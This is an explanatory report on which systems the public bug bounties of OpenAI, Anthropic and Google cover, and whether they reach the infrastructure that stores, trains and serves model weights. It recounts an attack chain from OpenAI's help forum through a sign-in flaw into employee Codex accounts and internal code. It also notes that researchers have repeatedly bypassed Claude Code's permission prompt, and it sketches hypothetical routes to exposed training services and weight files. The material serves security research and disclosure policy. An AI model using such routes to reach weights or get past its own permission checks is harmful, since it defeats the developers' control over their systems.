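# What the public bug bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover, and whether they reach model weights

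## How a bug bounty sets its scope, and where model weights are kept

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a public bug bounty, a standing offer open to anyone who follows the published rules. Google has run its Vulnerability Reward Program since November 2010. OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs.

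Bounties of this kind developed around websites and apps, where the usual fear is a leak of customer data or a hijacked account. An AI developer must also protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. How much a bounty helps protect the weights depends on where copies are kept and what the rules put in scope.

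### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Model weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". For the largest models, these files run to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND that much of the later work on the subject builds on.

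Producing the weights is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, but to run a stolen copy needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into, which may be possible to work out from the weights) and enough computing power to generate answers. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

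The developer cannot undo the theft either. It can close the account of a customer who misuses a model through an API, the interface by which other software sends the model requests, but it cannot cut off someone who holds the weights. Microsoft (2026), in a letter about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, wrote that a holder can inspect the model, modify it, and run it on their own infrastructure. OpenAI told the US telecommunications agency NTIA that it preferred an API partly because access to an openly released model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up. A theft removes the same control without the developer's consent, and perhaps without its knowledge. By 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and possibly of a second.

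### Where the copies are

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that companies can centralize model weights on secured servers, which they cannot do with research know-how spread across code, documents and people's heads. But weights are useful only while a computer is running them. In its 2024 post, OpenAI contrasts them on this point with the master keys used to verify websites' identities and with some cryptocurrency wallets, which their owners can disconnect from the internet.

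Training and backups both create more copies of the weights. In reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, the training software makes a new version of the weights at every step and sends it directly to the engines that generate the answers. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing AI chips between models, explains that this version then exists only in those engines, not in storage. Developers also save finished versions to storage and back them up. Even if a backup is encrypted, an attacker who copies it has only a small key left to steal, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes.

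Serving a model to customers spreads copies of its weights most widely. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while serving has to run on rented chips, in shared data centers and across many locations. The copies used for serving also stay unchanged through millions of requests, which gives an attacker a stable target.

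### From the public internet to a stored copy

Seven layers lie between a member of the public and the stored weights. Most of the examples below come from *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI's description of its own arrangements in June 2024. Anthropic and Google may well divide the layers differently.

1. The public application and API. Anyone with an account can send a request here, and the request travels on to a machine that holds a running copy of the model.
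2. Serving systems. These machines load the weights into the memory of AI chips and produce the answers. They need the weights in readable form, so encryption in storage does little against an attacker who already controls them. In 2024 OpenAI wanted chips that would do the decrypting themselves, but considered the technology nascent.
3. Cloud accounts and keys. OpenAI built its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and relied on Microsoft's identity service to check logins. Separate key management services hold the credentials and other secrets.
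4. Staff devices and business software. These are the laptops, email, chat and code-building tools of an ordinary company. An attacker who takes over an employee's account inherits whatever that employee can reach.
5. The research network. Staff connect to it through a VPN, an encrypted private link. OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list.
6. The training cluster. Here the chips train new models and run experiments, under software that limits what each job may touch.
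7. Weight storage. OpenAI kept these storage accounts on private connections, required several people to approve access, and let each grant of access expire.

OpenAI has since reported new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August. The controls are meant to stop one compromised job from opening a path by itself to the internet or to other internal networks. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold until staff could move them behind the new controls.

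Weight infrastructure means the systems that store, train or serve weights, together with the accounts, keys and networks that control access to them. It doesn't include the public application or an engineer's laptop, though an attacker could use either to get closer to it. An attacker doesn't have to cross all seven layers in order. Someone using the API gets close to a running copy of the model after crossing two of them, and someone who hijacks an employee's account may reach the research network without going through the public product. A thorough test of the application can therefore miss the route through staff accounts.

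*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter isolation for model weights. It would keep them in "Weight Enclaves", small zones inside a research network that has no outside connection. Only work that needs direct access to the weights would run there, such as training, serving, fine-tuning and the study of a model's inner workings. A physical cap on outgoing bandwidth would stop terabytes of data from leaving even if every other defense failed. The document is a draft aimed at 2028 or 2029 and does not describe what any company has built.

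### Four ways of letting outsiders test

Companies that want outsiders to look for flaws have several arrangements to choose from, and a public bug bounty is only the most visible.

| Arrangement | Who may take part | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | Usually what any customer has | The rules, and some reports after the company closes them |
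| Private bounty | Researchers whom the company selects | Can include logins for areas closed to the public | By default, nothing |
| Vulnerability disclosure program | Usually anyone; usually no payment | Usually what any visitor has | The rules, and often thanks to the finder |
| Commissioned test | An outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract grants, including internal networks | Whatever the company chooses to release |

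A vulnerability disclosure program often covers more than a bug bounty does. In *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, written for HackerOne, Matthews gives the example of a company that accepts reports on all its web domains but pays only for flaws in certain applications. Matthews also considers private programs a better fit for sensitive assets that need strict access controls, a description that closely fits the systems that hold model weights.

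Companies also have a practical reason to keep a program private. Every program on HackerOne starts that way, and the number of reports can rise five to tenfold when a company opens its program to everyone, according to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*. For more exclusive programs, HackerOne offers researchers who have passed an identity or background check, according to its *Help Center*.

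The public learns little about private programs. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (version of July 27, 2026) make strict non-disclosure the default for them. Commissioned tests can be just as opaque. In its June 2024 post, OpenAI said that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tested its research environment, but it didn't name the firm or publish the findings. The lack of a public bounty for a system therefore doesn't show that nobody from outside has tested it.

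### From a test to a payment

A researcher who finds a flaw writes a report with steps that let the company reproduce it. Someone then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. At the software company GitLab, according to its *HackerOne Process*, staff review HackerOne's own check, look for duplicates and out-of-scope reports, calculate a severity score, and pass valid reports to the engineers. Many reports are closed early. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a company can close a report as a duplicate, as informative (true, but nothing to fix) or as not applicable, which takes five points off the researcher's reputation on the platform. After a fix, the researcher may test again before the company marks the report as resolved.

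The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the version 4.0 bands as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). Part of the score reflects how hard the attack is. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), this depends on whether the attacker can work over a network or needs physical access to the machine, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The rest reflects harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to a guide by the GitHub user anpa1200, version 4.0 rates harm to the system under attack separately from harm to other systems. That suits layered systems, since a flaw in an API server may matter mostly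 for its effect on the systems behind it.

Still, CVSS is a poor gauge of how serious a theft of weights would be, and NIST warns that it "is not a measure of risk". The base score grades a loss of confidentiality only as none, low or high, so the theft of a complete customer database and the theft of a leading model's complete weights can both be rated "high". A company can correct for this with an optional set of metrics that reflect its own circumstances.

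Payment depends only loosely on severity. Some companies publish a table of amounts, and under Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* the researcher gets the amount listed on the day of the report. Google's rules, as of February 2025, set rewards by the importance of the product and the type of flaw. HackerOne lets the company decide whether to pay and how much.

### Safe harbor

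Testing someone else's computers can be a crime or grounds for a lawsuit, so researchers need permission they can rely on afterwards. Safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against research that follows its rules. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy does not affect civil claims under the same law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so the company's promise still matters.

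Adopting a standard safe harbor does not add any system to a program's scope, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* treats research within the company's policy as authorized but adds that GitHub cannot bind third parties. If a developer keeps its weights on a rented cloud, as OpenAI did on Azure in 2024, the developer's permission does not settle whether a researcher may attack the cloud provider's own systems.

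### Three questions inside "in scope"

People use "in scope" to mean three separate things: that a researcher may test a system, that the company allows a method of attack, or that it would pay for a finding.

HackerOne's *Defining Scope* explains that a company decides for each asset whether researchers may submit reports about it and, separately, whether those reports can earn money. Methods and legal protection usually have their own sections. Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026, for instance, has separate sections for findings that earn no reward, rules for researchers' behavior, and safe harbor. Lists of paid targets also tend to start short. HackerOne's *Scope Best Practices* recommends paying for specific assets only and widening the list slowly, so a system's absence from a list may reflect caution, lack of staff, or no decision at all.

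An invented developer, Norwood, pays for reports of flaws in its chat application and accepts unpaid reports about its careers website. Its rules forbid phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and offer safe harbor, or legal protection, to anyone who complies. A researcher opens two accounts in the chat application and discovers that one can read the other's conversations. Norwood pays her because the rules allow both the target and the method. She then finds an equally serious flaw in the careers site, again using permitted methods, and Norwood thanks her and fixes it but pays nothing. If she had entered the chat application with a password phished from an employee, she would have lost both the payment and the legal protection, because the ban on phishing applies even to permitted targets.

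Norwood's rules do not mention the server that stores its weights, so they neither ban nor permit probing it. A researcher who probed it would do so at her own legal risk. If a flaw in the chat application exposed a key to that server, Norwood would pay for the flaw because the application is a paid target. Whether the researcher may try the key depends on how far the rules let her go once she has shown that the flaw works.

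## Products and systems listed for testing by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each describe the scope of their security bounties by naming particular products and code repositories and by using broad phrases such as "our infrastructure". Customers use most of the named targets every day. The broad phrases could cover much more, perhaps even a training cluster, but it is hard to tell from the published wording.

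### OpenAI's list at the 2023 launch

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on Bugcrowd on April 11, 2023. Rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000, depending on the severity and impact of the flaw. Researchers had found 14 vulnerabilities by the time Fortune (2023) covered the launch a day later, and the average payout was $1,287.50.

OpenAI's launch rules sorted the targets into six groups, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*: ChatGPT, the API, OpenAI's API keys, its corporate targets at third parties, "OpenAI Research Org" and "other OpenAI targets". Rewards differed by group, and bugs in some groups could not earn the full $20,000. The list was wide for a new program, given HackerOne's advice to start with a few specific assets. OpenAI can edit its Bugcrowd page at any time, so its current list may differ.

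ChatGPT and the API make up layer 1 of the seven layers described earlier, and the serving systems directly behind them are layer 2. If an API flaw let a researcher run commands on a machine that holds a copy of the model, the researcher would presumably report it as an API flaw, even though the damage would be in layer 2.

The third-party corporate targets belong to layer 4 (staff devices and business software). TechTarget described them as third-party corporate accounts belonging to OpenAI, while Fortune wrote of the streams that share OpenAI's data with outside providers. Both descriptions concern OpenAI's own information, wherever it is stored. For example, a researcher might find an internal planning document that anyone with the link can open. OpenAI cannot authorize researchers to break into the document service itself, because another company runs it.

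OpenAI's group for API keys is further from the weights than its name suggests. An API key is a string that identifies a paying account when software sends a request to a model. Customers often leak these keys, usually by publishing code that contains them. Whoever finds one can use the model at the customer's expense but gets no further than layer 1. The keys that matter for weights are the credentials of layer 3, which open cloud accounts and storage. Leaking one of those would be far more serious, but the group's name doesn't make clear whether OpenAI meant to include them.

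"OpenAI Research Org" is the only one of the six names that suggests research systems. It could refer to a public website, a web domain that research staff use, or something more sensitive. In June 2024, OpenAI said that staff reached its research network through an encrypted private link, so an outsider who followed the rules would have seen only what the research organization exposed to the internet. The group may have covered the edge of layer 5, but it probably could not have let anyone test layers 6 and 7, the training cluster and the weight storage, unless something had already gone wrong.

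Cloud resources, such as storage accounts and rented servers, do not appear in any of the six group names. They could count as API targets if they support the API, or as other OpenAI targets if they don't. A researcher who found an open storage account in 2023 could reasonably have reported it, but could not have told from the group names alone which reward tier applied.

OpenAI refused reports about the content of model answers from the first day of its bug bounty. Since March 2026, it has run a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems, even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

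### Rewards from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI made the first large increase to its maximum bounty, from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The announcement also describes the bounty as covering "our infrastructure and products", which is broader than any of the launch groups except the catch-all, but the binding rules are on Bugcrowd.

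OpenAI added temporary bonuses at the same time. According to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*, the bonuses ran until April 30, 2025 and applied to access-control flaws rated P1 to P3. Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, the most urgent, to P5. An access-control flaw lets one user see or do something reserved for another, like the flaw that exposed other people's conversations in the Norwood example.

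By March 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since the launch, or roughly a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The magazine says they were in OpenAI's "product offerings", which is consistent with researchers in the program spending most of their time on layer 1. The total doesn't show how many were serious or whether any led to deeper layers.

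The second increase, at the start of November 2026, raised ordinary rewards more than the maximum. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI raised its reward ranges for flaws of medium severity and above. The middle of each range is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or the API Platform can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. The ceiling for exceptional critical findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, gives the total as "nearly" $172,000.

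Any researcher can work towards two kinds of bonus. A high-quality report earns a multiplier on the base bounty, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the bug. A five-tier loyalty program pays larger bonuses at higher tiers. OpenAI also plans short campaigns, each with its own pool of money, for people who test newly launched features. The new ranges apply to reports still awaiting an award, and OpenAI will top up bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days.

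Pogorelec's account of these changes mentions no new targets. The payments favor ChatGPT, Codex, the API Platform and new features, which all belong to layer 1. A flaw in a deeper layer might still qualify as an exceptional critical finding, because Pogorelec does not tie the $100,000 ceiling to core products. But a researcher deciding what to test would have a much clearer idea of the likely payment for a flaw in ChatGPT.

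### How an excluded forum led to internal code

A case from July 2026 shows how OpenAI treats a finding that falls only partly within its list. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron got from OpenAI's help forum into its internal code. They first took control of the forum, which a company called Discourse hosts for OpenAI and where users can log in with an OpenAI account. Because of a flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in service, whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there, including OpenAI employees. The researchers used one employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal code repository.

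The team reported the problem through Bugcrowd on July 25, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. When OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1, it commented that testing against the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". It said the award recognized "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

OpenAI paid for the flaw in its own sign-in service but declined to endorse the route by which the researchers had reached it. This was more generous than Norwood's rules would have been, but one decision doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will do the same again. The payment also doesn't amount to permission for what happened on the forum. Discourse has its own program on HackerOne, and the team reported the forum's flaw there on the same day.

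The route went beyond the public product. The sign-in service is in layer 3 because it checks accounts, and the employee accounts and internal repository are in layer 4. A Codex account can lead to its user's code, which for an employee can include OpenAI's, so a product in layer 1 can become a way into layer 4. rootxharsh and colleagues believed they could potentially have reached other connected services, such as Slack and email.

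They do not report reaching any weights. If staff still needed a Microsoft login and the private link to reach the research network, as they did in 2024, taking over a ChatGPT account would not by itself have given access to it. Internal code can still help a thief, since it may describe the systems that protect the weights or contain a credential left in by mistake.

The $6,500 award was modest for this kind of access, though OpenAI's comment doesn't include the severity rating it was based on. The award also came two months before the new rates, too early for the 30-day top-up.

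### Anthropic's move from a disclosure program to a bounty

The first version of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne, dated August 6, 2024, applied to "any digital assets" that the company owned, operated or maintained, and did not mention payment. Taken literally, this covered all seven layers, but Anthropic may not have intended that. The text appears to be a standard form with the name filled in, since the company appears throughout as "Anthropic (VDP)".

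Anthropic replaced the broad version after four weeks, on September 3, 2024, according to the program's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new version covered "all internet-facing information systems, applications, or websites owned, operated, or controlled by us". It excluded anything that a third party owned, operated or controlled, even if its address was under an Anthropic domain. OpenAI's exclusion of its Discourse forum follows the same logic.

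Anthropic kept this definition until the program closed in May 2026. Revisions before then mostly dealt with how researchers should behave and report. From September 27, 2024, researchers had to register test accounts with an email address from HackerOne and label their traffic, so that Anthropic could tell them from attackers. By February 23, 2026, they also had to provide a working demonstration of every flaw, and Anthropic could close false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI.

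Before it had a public bounty, Anthropic ran private bounty programs on HackerOne. According to its Transparency Hub, these covered vulnerabilities in its models and ordinary security flaws. Such programs are confidential by default, so it is unclear whether invited researchers tested deeper layers of Anthropic's systems or only the same websites and apps as everyone else.

The public bounty's policy is dated May 7, 2026, and was still current in June. Anthropic closed the disclosure program on May 7 too, and removed the program's text within about 17 minutes of posting the bounty policy. The old page now has only a notice directing researchers to the bounty.

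After the merger, researchers could earn money for reports that had previously earned none. The merger also removed the only passage in which Anthropic had plainly defined which systems outsiders could test. The bounty policy has no equivalent section. In the closest substitute, Anthropic describes the program as focused on vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code".

That sentence opens the section on model safety and explains why Anthropic won't accept reports of jailbreaks and harmful answers through this program and asks for them by email instead. It is meant to distinguish security flaws from problems with what the model writes. Readers could fairly take "infrastructure" to include a training cluster, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen the word to settle that point.

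### Core and non-core targets

HackerOne stores a program's list of assets separately from its policy text. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the makers of an AI tool for security testing, reports that each asset in the list has a type, an identifier and a maximum severity. Of 292 paid programs that pwnkit checked, 23 had no usable assets in the list, so researchers had to find the actual scope in the policy text.

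Anthropic's policy, by contrast, divides targets into core and non-core but doesn't fully list either, referring instead to assets "otherwise defined as core". A researcher therefore needs the asset list to know what a flaw is likely to be worth.

The policy gives several rules for applying the distinction. A product or feature released as a research preview or beta counts as non-core for its first month. Flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that build and test code stored on GitHub, also count as non-core if they occur in a listed code repository, unless the researcher shows that they affect a core asset. This second rule matters for anything deeper than layer 1 because these jobs often hold credentials for other systems, and the rule lets Anthropic consider what a flaw can reach as well as where it starts.

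OpenAI plans to pay bonuses to people who test new features soon after launch, presumably to find early flaws quickly. Anthropic instead classes its previews and betas as non-core for a month, perhaps because a preview changes every few days and its own staff are still finding the obvious bugs.

The policy discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in more detail than any other product. The agent normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Researchers have evidently found many ways around this, because Anthropic says it is working on a general fix and will probably close further reports as duplicates. Anthropic also doesn't count it as a flaw if Claude Code changes a file while set to accept edits automatically and other software then runs that file. These notes concern the customer's computer, not Anthropic's servers.

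The only amount in the policy text is $100, which Anthropic may pay when a report leads to a clearer warning in the documentation, or when an outside company fixes the flaw and Anthropic coordinates the work. The second case could apply to model-weight infrastructure. For example, if a researcher found a flaw in a vendor's login software that also protected Anthropic's research systems, and the vendor fixed it, the rule suggests a discretionary payment of $100, regardless of how serious the risk was.

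Several flaws with the same underlying cause earn only one bounty. Researchers should normally report each flaw separately, but they may combine flaws when only the whole chain makes the impact clear. A chain like Hacktron's would fit that exception. But Anthropic says it does not normally reward account takeovers, so the same discovery might have earned nothing there.

### Where the named targets fall

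The table sorts the targets by the seven layers. The six OpenAI groups date from the launch, but only three products appear in the November 2026 reports.

| Target | Company and date | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, April 2023 and November 2026 | 1, public application |
| API, later API Platform | OpenAI, April 2023 and November 2026 | 1, with the serving systems of layer 2 directly behind |
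| Codex | OpenAI, November 2026 | 1, though an employee's account can lead to layer 4 |
| API keys | OpenAI, April 2023 | 1 for customers' keys |
| Third-party corporate targets | OpenAI, April 2023 | 4, business software |
| OpenAI Research Org | OpenAI, April 2023 | Unclear; at most the edge of layer 5 |
| Other OpenAI targets | OpenAI, April 2023 | Unclear |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, May 2026 | 1, running on the customer's machine |
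| Code repositories and their GitHub Actions | Anthropic, May 2026 | 4, code-building tools |
| "Our infrastructure" | OpenAI, March 2025; Anthropic, May 2026 | Possibly any |

No row names a serving system, a training cluster or weight storage. Their absence is not a ban on testing them, but it would be a mistake to read the last row as permission, since a company that wanted outsiders to test its weight storage would probably have listed it.

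### An exposed training service

Suppose that engineers at one of these companies use an internal service to start and stop training jobs. The service belongs to layer 6, only staff should be able to reach it, and it appears on no list of targets. Then somebody changes a network setting, and the service becomes reachable from the internet. A researcher looking through the company's web addresses finds it, opens it in a browser, and sees the names of running jobs without being asked for a password.

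Some organizations' rules would settle her position at once. GitHub accepts every address under its main domain except those on a short list, and states that it offers neither a reward nor legal protection for domains it owns but doesn't list. Under that rule, she would only need to check the address. CodeAI, the organization behind the code.org website, allows testing only on listed targets but has a separate rule for suspected flaws in unlisted assets. Under a rule like that, she could report what she had seen but should not test any further.

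OpenAI's published statements give her less support. Its 2023 list had a group for other OpenAI targets, and an exposed training service is an OpenAI target in the everyday sense, but that heading may only introduce a few more named domains. The 2025 reference to "our infrastructure" helps her a little, although an announcement is weak evidence if she has to defend herself in court. She can argue that OpenAI permits the test, but she can't be confident that it does.

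She is probably more likely to be paid than to prove that she had permission. OpenAI paid Hacktron for a serious flaw in its own sign-in service even though the researchers reached it through a site that OpenAI had excluded. OpenAI has not excluded the training service, and a way into a training cluster is arguably more serious than a sign-in flaw. The training service is not one of the three core products in the November report, but OpenAI could decide that the finding was exceptional, so the payment could be anywhere from nothing to about $172,000.

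At Anthropic, whether the service was in scope depends on when she found it, though neither version of the rules offered her payment. Between August 6 and September 3, 2024, the service was clearly one of Anthropic's "digital assets". She could have tested it by any method the rules allowed, and the policy treated such research as "authorized conduct". From then until May 2026, the program covered internet-facing systems. The service should have qualified, because it was facing the internet when she found it. Anthropic could argue, however, that "internet-facing" describes systems that are meant to be public, and this one was public by accident.

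The program covered systems that Anthropic controlled and excluded systems that a third party owned or operated. In the second period, both clauses would have applied to the same server if the service ran on a cloud provider's machines, because Anthropic would have controlled the software while the provider owned and operated the hardware. The sensible reading is that she could test Anthropic's software but not the provider's, though the policy wasn't explicit about this.

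Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026 and its guidelines favor the researcher in several ways. The service falls within "our infrastructure" on any ordinary reading, and the guidelines refer to testing "Anthropic's systems" in general. Unlike GitHub, Anthropic doesn't make its legal promise depend on the asset list. It promises not to pursue legal action if the researcher has made a good-faith effort to follow the policy and its guidelines.

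Anthropic alone decides whether she qualifies for the promise, which makes it weaker than it looks. It is also narrower than the promise in the first version of the disclosure program, which authorized the research outright. That matters because the main US anti-hacking law is largely about access without authorization, and a promise not to take legal action does not settle whether the access was authorized. The disclosure program carried HackerOne's standard safe harbor from September 2024 onwards, but the corresponding field in the bounty's record of May 7 is blank. It may be blank only because nobody had filled it in, so she can rely only on Anthropic's own wording.

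It is less clear whether Anthropic would pay her. Its list of unrewarded findings doesn't exclude an exposed internal service, but the reward depends on whether the asset is core, and an unlisted service has no classification. HackerOne lets a company declare open scope, which invites reports about anything it owns, and pwnkit found that 56 of 590 programs had done so in May 2026. That field is blank in Anthropic's record too. She might receive the reward for a core asset, since a training cluster is central to an AI developer's work, or she might receive only thanks.

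Her position would be stronger if she had reached the training service through a listed product, as with the exposed key in the Norwood example. If a flaw in the API let her send requests from one of the company's own servers, and one of those requests reached the training service, she could report the API flaw and cite that request as evidence of the flaw's severity. Anthropic's rule on combining flaws in one report fits this situation well.

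She can also report outside the bounty. In April 2025, OpenAI's website contact file for security researchers listed an email address and linked to a coordinated disclosure policy, separate from the bounty. In June 2026, Anthropic's equivalent file linked to a submission form and to a responsible disclosure policy on the company's own site. Anthropic's bounty policy also gives an email address for anyone unsure whether their research is allowed. She has already seen enough to write a useful report, so it makes sense to send it and ask before she accesses the service again.

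## Google's reward for stealing a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name any system that stores model weights as a target, but since October 2023 Google has listed model theft among the findings it may pay for. This outcome-based scope describes what an attack achieves and leaves open which system the attacker goes through. This suits model theft because Google's loss would be the same whichever route the thief took.

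### From "exact" to "complete"

Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bugs on October 26, 2023, as a table of attack scenarios marked in or out of scope. For example, a hidden instruction that made a model change a victim's account was in scope, while jailbreaks were out. Under model theft, Google accepted attacks that extract "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential or proprietary model. It rejected imprecise extraction, so a copy that behaves almost like the original would earn nothing, even though a thief might find it useful. It also rejected attacks on models that aren't confidential, such as those whose weights Google already offers for download.

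These criteria were at first part of Google's abuse program, which otherwise dealt with problems such as floods of fake reviews on Google Maps. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards from $100 to $13,337 according to how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. Google measured harm by privacy violations, financial loss and other damage to users, and by the number of users at risk. Stolen weights fit this scale badly because the first loss is Google's own, and any later victims of the stolen model may never have used a Google product.

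Google moved AI issues into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) promised a single set of rules and reward tables in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. The description of model theft now covers security flaws that let someone take complete and confidential model parameters (here meaning weights). Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives exposed Google APIs as an example. The new description doesn't mention architecture, and "complete" has replaced "exact".

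SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists three product tiers, which affect the size of a reward:

- Flagship: AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive.
- Standard: AI features in AI Studio, Jules and the non-core Workspace applications.
- Other: most remaining AI features in Google products.

The table below shows the highest base rewards at launch. The last column multiplies them by 1.5, as Google does for reports of exceptional quality, which must include a root cause analysis and a proposed fix.

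| Finding | Highest base reward | With the 1.5 multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions (changing a victim's account or data) | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Model theft | $5,000 | $7,500 |

Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the $5,000 figure for model theft and lists model theft among the "smaller issues", alongside flaws that help with phishing. By that figure, the move to a dedicated program cut the listed maximum for model theft by more than half, from $13,337. In standard products, the maximum for rogue actions falls to $15,000. Data exfiltration pays up to $15,000 in both upper tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest.

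These amounts may have changed since the launch, because Google can revise the table at any time. However, the reward changes that SecurityWeek reported in 2026 concerned Chrome and Android. In October, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) described a freeze that affected a separate program.

It is unclear whether anyone has collected the reward for model theft. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, but the announcement doesn't break the sum down by category. AI-related reports account for a small part of Google's bounty spending. Across all its programs, Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

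### The general and Cloud programs

Google runs its AI program alongside two older programs that offer much larger rewards. The general Vulnerability Reward Program covers, in principle, any web service owned by Google or an Alphabet subsidiary that handles "reasonably sensitive user data". Its February 2025 rules list whole domains, including google.com, youtube.com and deepmind.com.

The last of these domains belongs to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini. A domain is a set of web addresses, so an outsider can learn little from it about where Google keeps the weights. For a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a server, Google pays $75,000 if the server belongs to a normal Google application, but the reward can be as little as $1,337 if Google classes it as a low-priority acquisition. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, and the table doesn't show which class DeepMind's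 domain is in, so the reward for such a flaw there is unclear.

The Cloud program covers the computing and storage products that Google rents to other organizations. As of March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $50,000 to $101,010 for a breach of Google Cloud's production environment, the live systems behind those products. Examples include running code outside any sandbox (a sealed-off area for untrusted programs) and bypassing all access controls. The program doesn't authorize anyone to test customers' applications on Google's cloud. If another AI developer stored its weights there, a researcher would need that developer's permission.

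All three programs could plausibly apply to the same theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google considers an issue AI-related if interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of it.

### A server flaw that exposes stored weights

A researcher might find that a web application at an ordinary google.com address lets any visitor read files on its server. Testing this could return a list of folders, including one that appears to contain the saved weights of an unreleased Gemini model.

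This probably isn't an AI issue in Google's sense, though she might call it model theft. She never sent the model a prompt, and the flaw would have exposed payroll records just as easily if the server had held them. Unrestricted access to a file system or database, a category in the general program's table, fits better. Google pays $50,000 in that category for a normal Google application and $75,000 for one on a more sensitive domain.

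When Google launched the AI program, it said that one panel would review all rewards and pay the highest amount available across the abuse and security tables. If the panel accepted her report as both model theft and file access, she would get $50,000 rather than $5,000. Under the Cloud rules, Google similarly passes a report to whichever panel can pay the most.

The reward would vary widely depending on how the weights got out. The amounts below are base rewards from the rules of February and March 2025 and from the AI program's launch. The category given for each case is an interpretation.

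| How the weights get out | Closest category | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw gives control of Google Cloud's production systems | Cloud: production breach | $50,000 to $101,010 |
| A flaw in a normal application lets an attacker run commands on its server | General: remote code execution | $75,000 |
| A flaw in a normal application lets an attacker read any file on its server | General: unrestricted file access | $50,000 |
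| A normal application fails to check permissions and hands the files to a stranger | General: logic flaw affecting other data | $5,000 |
| An attacker reconstructs all the weights from the model's answers | AI: model theft | Up to $5,000 |
| An employee shares the folder publicly by mistake | General: incident | $500 |

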